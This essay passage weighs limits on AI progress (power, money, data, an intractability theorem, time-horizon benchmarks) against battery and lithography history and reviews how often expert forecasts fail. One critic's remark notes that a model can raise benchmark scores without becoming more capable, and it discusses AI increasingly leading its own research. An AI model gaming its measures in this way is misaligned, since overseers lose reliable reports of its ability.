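How tightly power limits a training run depends heavily on the design. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, works at 20% of capacity, and draws 1,400 watts including its share of the cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 116 million such chips for 100 days. They would draw 162 gigawatts, about a third of average US electricity use. If engineers double the utilisation, triple the chips' energy efficiency and let the run take 200 days, it needs 13.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought that a network of data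 centres might have 2 to 45 gigawatts by 2030.

Power is also cheap compared with chips, which supports the argument in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (Ho et al., 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. If a chip and its share of the building cost $40,000 and last five years, the electricity over that time costs about $4,900 at 8 cents per kWh. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only 11%, so AI companies can outbid most other users or build their own power stations. But power stations take years to build, so a shortage of power could still delay a training run.

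Money looks like the firmer constraint. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that AI infrastructure accounted for most of America's economic growth in 2025. If the four companies kept increasing their spending by 80% a year, they would spend about $7.8 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of the world's output. Investors might fund that if AI earned enough, but spending could not keep growing that fast for much longer.

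In 2025 Dettmers suggested that Google's latest model might signal a plateau, but the best evidence since then is against this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

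METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. In the formula, that help mostly raises the efficiency of algorithms, which Dettmers expected to yield only small refinements. His two years don't end until December 2027, but progress seems to have sped up in the first year.

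### The intractability theorem

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) made a mathematical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can draw error-free samples of what people do in any situation and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The engineer wants a program of limited length, which need only produce human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.

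According to their theorem, this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any polynomial as the situations get more complicated. Listing every situation is hopeless, since 300 yes-or-no facts can describe about 10^90 of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also rules out any fast alternative.

The proof uses another problem that is known to be hard. Someone receives samples and a promise that either a short program fits them perfectly or no short program does better than guessing, and has to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which almost no expert believes a fast method exists. The ideal engineer could solve it easily, by running the learning method on the samples and testing the resulting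 program on new ones. If the program beats guessing, a perfect one must exist. A fast way to learn human-like behaviour would therefore give a fast way to solve all those other problems. (Strictly, the proof assumes a close relative of P ≠ NP that also covers methods using random numbers.)

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, objected that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. Hirahara's result covers a learner that must cope with every possible source of samples, and some sources are very hard to learn from. The output of a good cipher, for example, looks like noise, although a short program containing the key would predict it perfectly. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is anything like a cipher. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would need to define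 "human-like" precisely and account for real learning systems finding some patterns much more easily than others.

Language models are good evidence for his side. They predict human text far better than guessing does, and developers trained them in months. A defender could answer that predicting text is a narrow part of human behaviour, or that the difficulty appears only in more complicated situations. The theorem doesn't establish either claim, though either might be true. Many NP-hard problems are also manageable in practice. For example, finding the shortest tour of a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no tour was shorter.

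So the theorem does state a hard limit, but on a learner that works for any data whatever. It would limit AI only if someone proved that human behaviour belongs among the hard cases. (Its authors also warned that a program can imitate behaviour without explaining how minds work, which could be right whatever happens to the theorem.)

### Running out of text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that developers of language models would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. It estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word). That estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for some repeated training on the same text.

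Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on AI forums, judged that training a model on the same text three times is about as useful as training it once on three times as much text.

A common recipe, from work at DeepMind in 2022, uses about 20 tokens for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so:

operations = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

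With 300 trillion tokens, this recipe allows 2.7 × 10^28 operations, more than 1,000 times GPT-4's training run. The run of 2 × 10^29 operations that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030 would take about 820 trillion tokens, so under this recipe public human text would run out before scaling reached that size. But the calculation applies only to one way of training on one kind of data, much as the 470 Wh/kg limit applies only to one pair of electrodes.

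Developers can also make data. In January 2026, a month after his essay on AGI, Dettmers himself described a cheap way to do it and wrote, "We are almost not data-limited." His team wanted to train a coding model but had only 32 GPUs and no practical way to collect enough real software faults. So they took working code, picked a function, and told an existing model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it. Usually there wasn't, but the model found something to improve anyway, and its attempts became training examples. With 51 types of bug, a codebase of 1,000 functions yields 51,000 examples. The team used this method to train a small model that matched the larger model it learned from, and could exceed it on private code that the larger model had not been trained on.

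The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for a broader test, in which a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which models learn to predict text, than better model designs did. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Counting the available text does not measure either of these improvements.

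Artificial data works less well where nobody can tell good examples from bad ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on other models' unfiltered output get worse. Data from the physical world is also expensive to collect, which is why Dettmers expects robots to have little impact. That cost may stay high for some time, though the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

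### What plays the part of the learning curve

Two AI trends resemble the falling price and rising range of batteries. The first is the falling price of a given level of ability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad set of exam questions fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

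The other is the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, then fits a curve:

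chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| | Batteries and electric cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Packs fell about 19% a year, 2010–2020 | GPT-3.5-level answers fell over 99% in two years |
| Performance | Median range doubled about every six years, 2011–2024 | Time horizon doubled about every seven months, 2019–2025, and more recently every four |
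| Requirement | A distance, such as 300 km | No agreed measure |
| Calculable ceiling | 470 Wh/kg for a nickel-rich cathode with graphite | About 200 times the energy efficiency of 2023 chips; none known for ability |

Errors in the times people take to complete tasks affect METR's time horizons more than the trend in those horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Timing people on long tasks is slow, and in January 2026 METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

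### Where the comparison with batteries breaks down

Battery range is measured in kilometres, which are the same for every carmaker, but AI horizons are measured in hours of work, which vary with the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's published figures for their internal work. The projection for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched each company's estimate to a projection for the same model, the projections were still 33 and 41 times the estimates.

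Part of the gap may come from internal requests that nobody could have completed. But a car's official range is rarely wrong by even a factor of two. Two careful forecasters, one plotting the benchmark trend and the other plotting office work, could disagree about what AI can do now, let alone the date of AGI.

METR's latest results suggest one reason for the gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve rapidly on tasks that a computer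 can mark.

AI has no limit like the one that a pair of electrodes sets on how much energy a battery can store. Engineers can estimate the most operations a silicon chip could do per joule, but nobody knows how few operations a given piece of thinking requires. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is possible at that power, at least in biological tissue. Dettmers argues that human intelligence has already reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not supply the energy for a baby with a bigger brain, but that limit does not apply to data centres.

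The biggest difference is that AI can work on AI. Better batteries brought in money for research, but no battery ever designed its successor. Suppose that every doubling of the total research done so far produces r doublings in the efficiency of AI software, and that AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Then:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

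If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.5, five doublings take about 20 months, each faster than the last. If r is 0.7, they take nearly five years and keep slowing down. Dettmers's rule that progress needs exponentially growing resources is consistent with both cases, because the resources would be growing too. His argument requires r to be below 1, at least with a fixed supply of chips, but he doesn't measure it.

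### The timing dispute of 2026

In July 2025 Dwarkesh Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In November he said he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

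AI's mathematical results did the most to persuade Patel. Models still rarely produce deep new questions, which mathematicians value more than long lists of settled conjectures. But Patel thinks AI companies want exactly what the models are good at. Trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that make training more efficient is valuable, even without a new theory. He also cites figures from the companies. The OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

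One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. Patel largely agreed, replying that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and that a model that can solve a Millennium problem still can't edit his videos. He expects narrow skill at AI research to produce the general ability later. Another critic said that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because a model can raise its score without getting more capable. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures would help with learning speed, but METR's results on judgement give the critic some support.

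Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10 to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will improve itself fast enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months on a fixed supply of chips. He thinks there is too little evidence for a higher estimate. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. On that view, a brilliant AI researcher would speed up only one of the many things that have to change.

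The two positions are closer than their dates, 2030 and 2040, suggest. Patel's date is for AI that equals the best experts, while Erdil's is for the automation of all work, which could come years later. Erdil's 20% is also a large probability for such an event. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

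Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR, in its study of Anthropic, saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This favours Patel, but a twofold speed-up at a company that is also adding chips is weak evidence about the value of r when the supply of chips is fixed. Outsiders also can't easily check the study, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, so his forecast will be among the first that can be tested.

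## How often experts are wrong about what is impossible

Battery experts, truckmakers and AI researchers have all made forecasts that proved too pessimistic. But collecting more such cases would not show how often pessimists are wrong, because people write about the predictions of impossibility that failed and soon forget the ones that were correct. Measuring an error rate requires a set of forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

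The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the strongest claim about the error rate. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but that when he says it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". The philosopher Toby Ord is more careful in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He thinks confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but that their record is too poor for us to risk our lives on it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Ord and Yudkowsky both rely heavily on the examples of the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi and the aviator Wilbur Wright.

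### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agreed with Ord and Yudkowsky but thought that their examples were weaker than they looked.

In September 1933 Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". By Ord's account, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Ord adds in a footnote that Rutherford's confidence had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way. Historians disagree about the exact date of Szilard's idea, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon. Rutherford was also talking only about bombarding atoms with particles, which he called a poor and inefficient way to produce energy. He was right about that method, and reactors don't use it.

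One commenter replied that the connection with Szilard makes the case stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to provoke a discovery, and this shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter added that if such dismissals regularly provoked discoveries, experts would be least reliable on the most important questions. Aird accepted part of this argument but doubted that dismissals have this effect often enough to outweigh experts' usual tendency to be somewhat right.

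In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he led the first one. When asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent. Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird points out that events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have made no error. Commenters gave two good replies. First, a listener who takes "remote possibility" to mean one in a thousand is just as misled as if the forecast had been wrong. Second, Fermi knew as much as anyone, yet he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he built one. Asking for a number, as Fermi's colleagues did, easily solves the first problem.

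The evidence about Wright is weaker. In a 1908 speech, he recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. The remark was private, and he made it once during years of work on the problem. He may have embellished the story, misremembered it, or been in a bad mood in 1901. The commenter who defended the Rutherford example complained that these are speculations without evidence. That is true, but one recollection by the man the story flatters isn't much evidence either.

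Yudkowsky adds that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. But the governments involved had kept their work secret, and even Harry Truman didn't learn of the American project until he became president. The public's surprise is therefore weak evidence of what informed physicists would have forecast.

Aird's most important objection is about selection. Suppose experts declared 1,000 things impossible and were right about 990 of them. Their ten errors would still outnumber the failures Ord and Yudkowsky cite. Aird concludes that finding a few such errors is almost as likely if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time.

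Daniel Kokotajlo answered that hand-picked examples carry information if they come from a small enough set. If flight and nuclear weapons are among the 100 most important technologies, then at least 2% of those technologies took nearly everyone by surprise. Another commenter thought Aird could find similar excuses for the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. This is probably the best reply, because today's denials are often no more careful than Rutherford's. The examples show that an expert's denial isn't proof, but they can't support Clarke's claim that such a denial is "very probably" wrong.

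### Studies that scored whole sets of forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports finding only a few studies that scored large sets of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and he thought all of them were hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a forecaster in 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, and there is usually nothing to compare their forecasts with, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time. Without a comparison, a forecaster can get a high score by predicting only easy things.

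In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one of the most famous sets of technology forecasts, a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the panel judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, so on the most natural reading they were hugely overconfident. The panel rated the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere highly, and rated those about human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives poorly.

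In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones did. The predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

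Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much better accuracy in 81 forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored them, giving partial credit to forecasts that were half right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of mental health care, in which 13 of 18 predictions made in 1981 were right thirty years later.

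| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 in total | 10 or less | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 or more | 14% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 | about 45% |
| Mental health study | 18 | 30 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–29 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it arrived. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a failure if the technology arrived ten years early. Neither figure is a general measure of how well experts forecast.

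Readers can disagree widely about how accurate the same list of predictions is. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy. A software engineer who checked the list behind that claim, reading each prediction as written, scored it at 7%. The engineer also scored other futurists from a list on Wikipedia and gave none of them more than about 10%. People who knew one industry in depth did much better, although the engineer had picked them partly because they seemed to have good records.

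Muehlhauser commissioned a larger study to avoid some of these problems. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, energy and the economy, and managed to check 435 of them. The checked forecasts beat random guessing, and again missed in both directions about equally often. But Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by how the study modelled random guessing.

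### Nobody has scored the denials separately

None of these studies compares how often "it cannot be done" forecasts and "it will be done" forecasts were right, so their hit rates can't confirm or refute Clarke's law.

Some of the sets do contain denials, or predictions that something would not happen. Kahn and Wiener listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever", but Albright's panel scored only the 100 positive forecasts. Nine of the 18 mental health predictions were denials. Five of the 18 were wrong, so between four and nine of the denials were right, depending on how many of those five were denials. That gives a success rate for denials of between 44% and 100%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

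The military set has five denials, all from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He expected no laser weapons or electromagnetic guns on vehicles or aircraft by 2020, no battery-driven battlefield vehicles, no lighter tanks, and no networks able to distribute images on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti don't publish a separate score for each. On an ordinary reading, O'Hanlon was right about the guns and the tanks and wrong about the networks. The other two depend on whether experimental lasers and small battery-driven robots count. They probably do under the study's rule, which made positive forecasts easy to get right and denials hard to get right.

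The positive forecasts offer some indirect evidence. At least 55 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had not clearly arrived by 2000, so a sceptic who answered "not by 2000" to every item would have been right more often than they were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against bold claims, though he chose which claims to bet on. Forecasts that something will not happen by a given date are therefore often right. This is much weaker evidence about claims that something can never be done, since an innovation that missed 2000 may have arrived later. It also concerns things that optimists had proposed, and experts may do better or worse on things they themselves call impossible.

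The experts in Meng and colleagues' study of energy costs leaned towards pessimism, but they were forecasting prices, not calling anything impossible.

### When AI experts were too optimistic

For decades, the famous errors about AI were too optimistic. Muehlhauser reviewed old AI forecasts in their original context and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to design better machines in about 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

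People have exaggerated this record as well. The most notorious quotation, a promise attributed to Minsky of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also misnamed the computing pioneer Alan Turing as "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment.

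A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer sample. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. No such machine existed by 2022, so a majority were too optimistic, but the largest single group gave the most cautious answer.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had embarrassed the field. Their caution served them well for decades, but it had become a poor guide by 2023, when AI researchers still gave only even odds that AI would solve within 27 years a problem it went on to solve in three. Whether a field's past forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic is therefore weak evidence about which way its next one will err.

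### A technology needs only one route

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Technology Forecasting* that competent critics go wrong by examining one design, finding a step that will probably fail, and concluding that the goal is out of reach. But the goal fails only if every possible design fails. If five independent designs each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67% (1 − 0.8^5).

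A critic could correctly judge that each of the five routes will probably fail and still be wrong to call the technology infeasible, because only one has to work. Argonne's experts were in a worse position with car batteries, since the route that worked was not on their list.

The same reasoning applies to the steps within a design. If a project needs five steps and has one method for each, and each method has a 50% chance of working, the project has a 3% chance of success (0.5^5). With three such independent methods for each step, each step has an 87.5% chance and the project has a 51% chance. Multiplying the chances of the steps is therefore misleading unless each figure includes all the alternatives for that step. Branwen's examples include the wartime atomic bomb project, which pursued several ways of making bomb material because any one of them might fail.

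The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, but routes often share an obstacle. In the table below, each route still has a 20% chance of success overall, but part of the risk comes from a single problem that would block all five.

| Chance that a shared problem defeats every route | Chance for each route without that problem | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 67% |
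| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 75% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, having five routes is no better than having one, so counting routes is useful only if the forecaster also checks what they have in common. Driverless cars were close to this case, because every design had to handle rare events without a human. Fusion power may be another example, because physicists have pursued several kinds of reactor since the 1950s, but all of them must confine extremely hot fuel. None yet produces electricity for sale.

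Branwen allows two exceptions. One is a hard limit, such as a law of thermodynamics, which blocks every route. The other is a step that every version needs and that has no known substitute. He is less persuaded by proofs that a problem is computationally hard, like the one van Rooij and colleagues used against AI, because a good approximation or an easier version of the problem is often enough.

Most of his examples are successes, so his argument has the same selection problem as Ord's. Anyone can also imagine extra routes for a favourite technology, but routes with no chance of working don't make success more likely. The argument is most convincing where several groups are already getting results by different methods. It gives no date, so it can't support a promise that something will work by next year.

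### A physical limit that kept moving

Even an apparent hard limit can depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. The economist Rebecca Henderson studied an example in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995). Chipmakers print circuits by optical lithography, in which light shines through a patterned mask and a lens onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist. Engineers repeatedly predicted that this method was about to reach its physical limit and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. The limit comes from a standard formula:

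smallest feature = k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k depends on the resist, the mask and how precisely the factory controls the process. With round figures for the equipment of each period, the formula gives:

| Period | k | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 0.8 | 436 nm | 0.35 | 1,000 nm |
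| Mid-1990s | 0.6 | 365 nm | 0.60 | 365 nm |
| 2010s | 0.28 | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm |

The formula stayed correct, but forecasters wrongly treated its inputs as fixed. Henderson found that the limit moved because lenses and other components improved more than expected, and because chipmakers' needs and abilities changed. For example, a wider aperture prints finer lines but keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, which is proportional to wavelength / aperture². This depth falls by a factor of about 3.5 from the first row to the second. An engineer who assumed that chipmakers would always need the old depth would have ruled out the wider lens, but chipmakers learned to make flatter wafers and work with less depth. Similarly, fast charging reduced the range that drivers of electric cars needed.

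Engineers later got past two more barriers. The aperture can't exceed 1 in air, so they put water between the lens and the wafer. When a factory prints closely spaced lines in one exposure, k can't fall below 0.25, which sets a floor of about 36 nm for the equipment in the last row. That limit is hard, but it applies only to a single exposure, so manufacturers went below it by splitting the pattern across several. Around 2019 they began using extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, for the finest layers of their most advanced chips. The older method needed replacing for those layers only after it had reached features about 25 times smaller than the formula had seemed to allow in the early 1980s.
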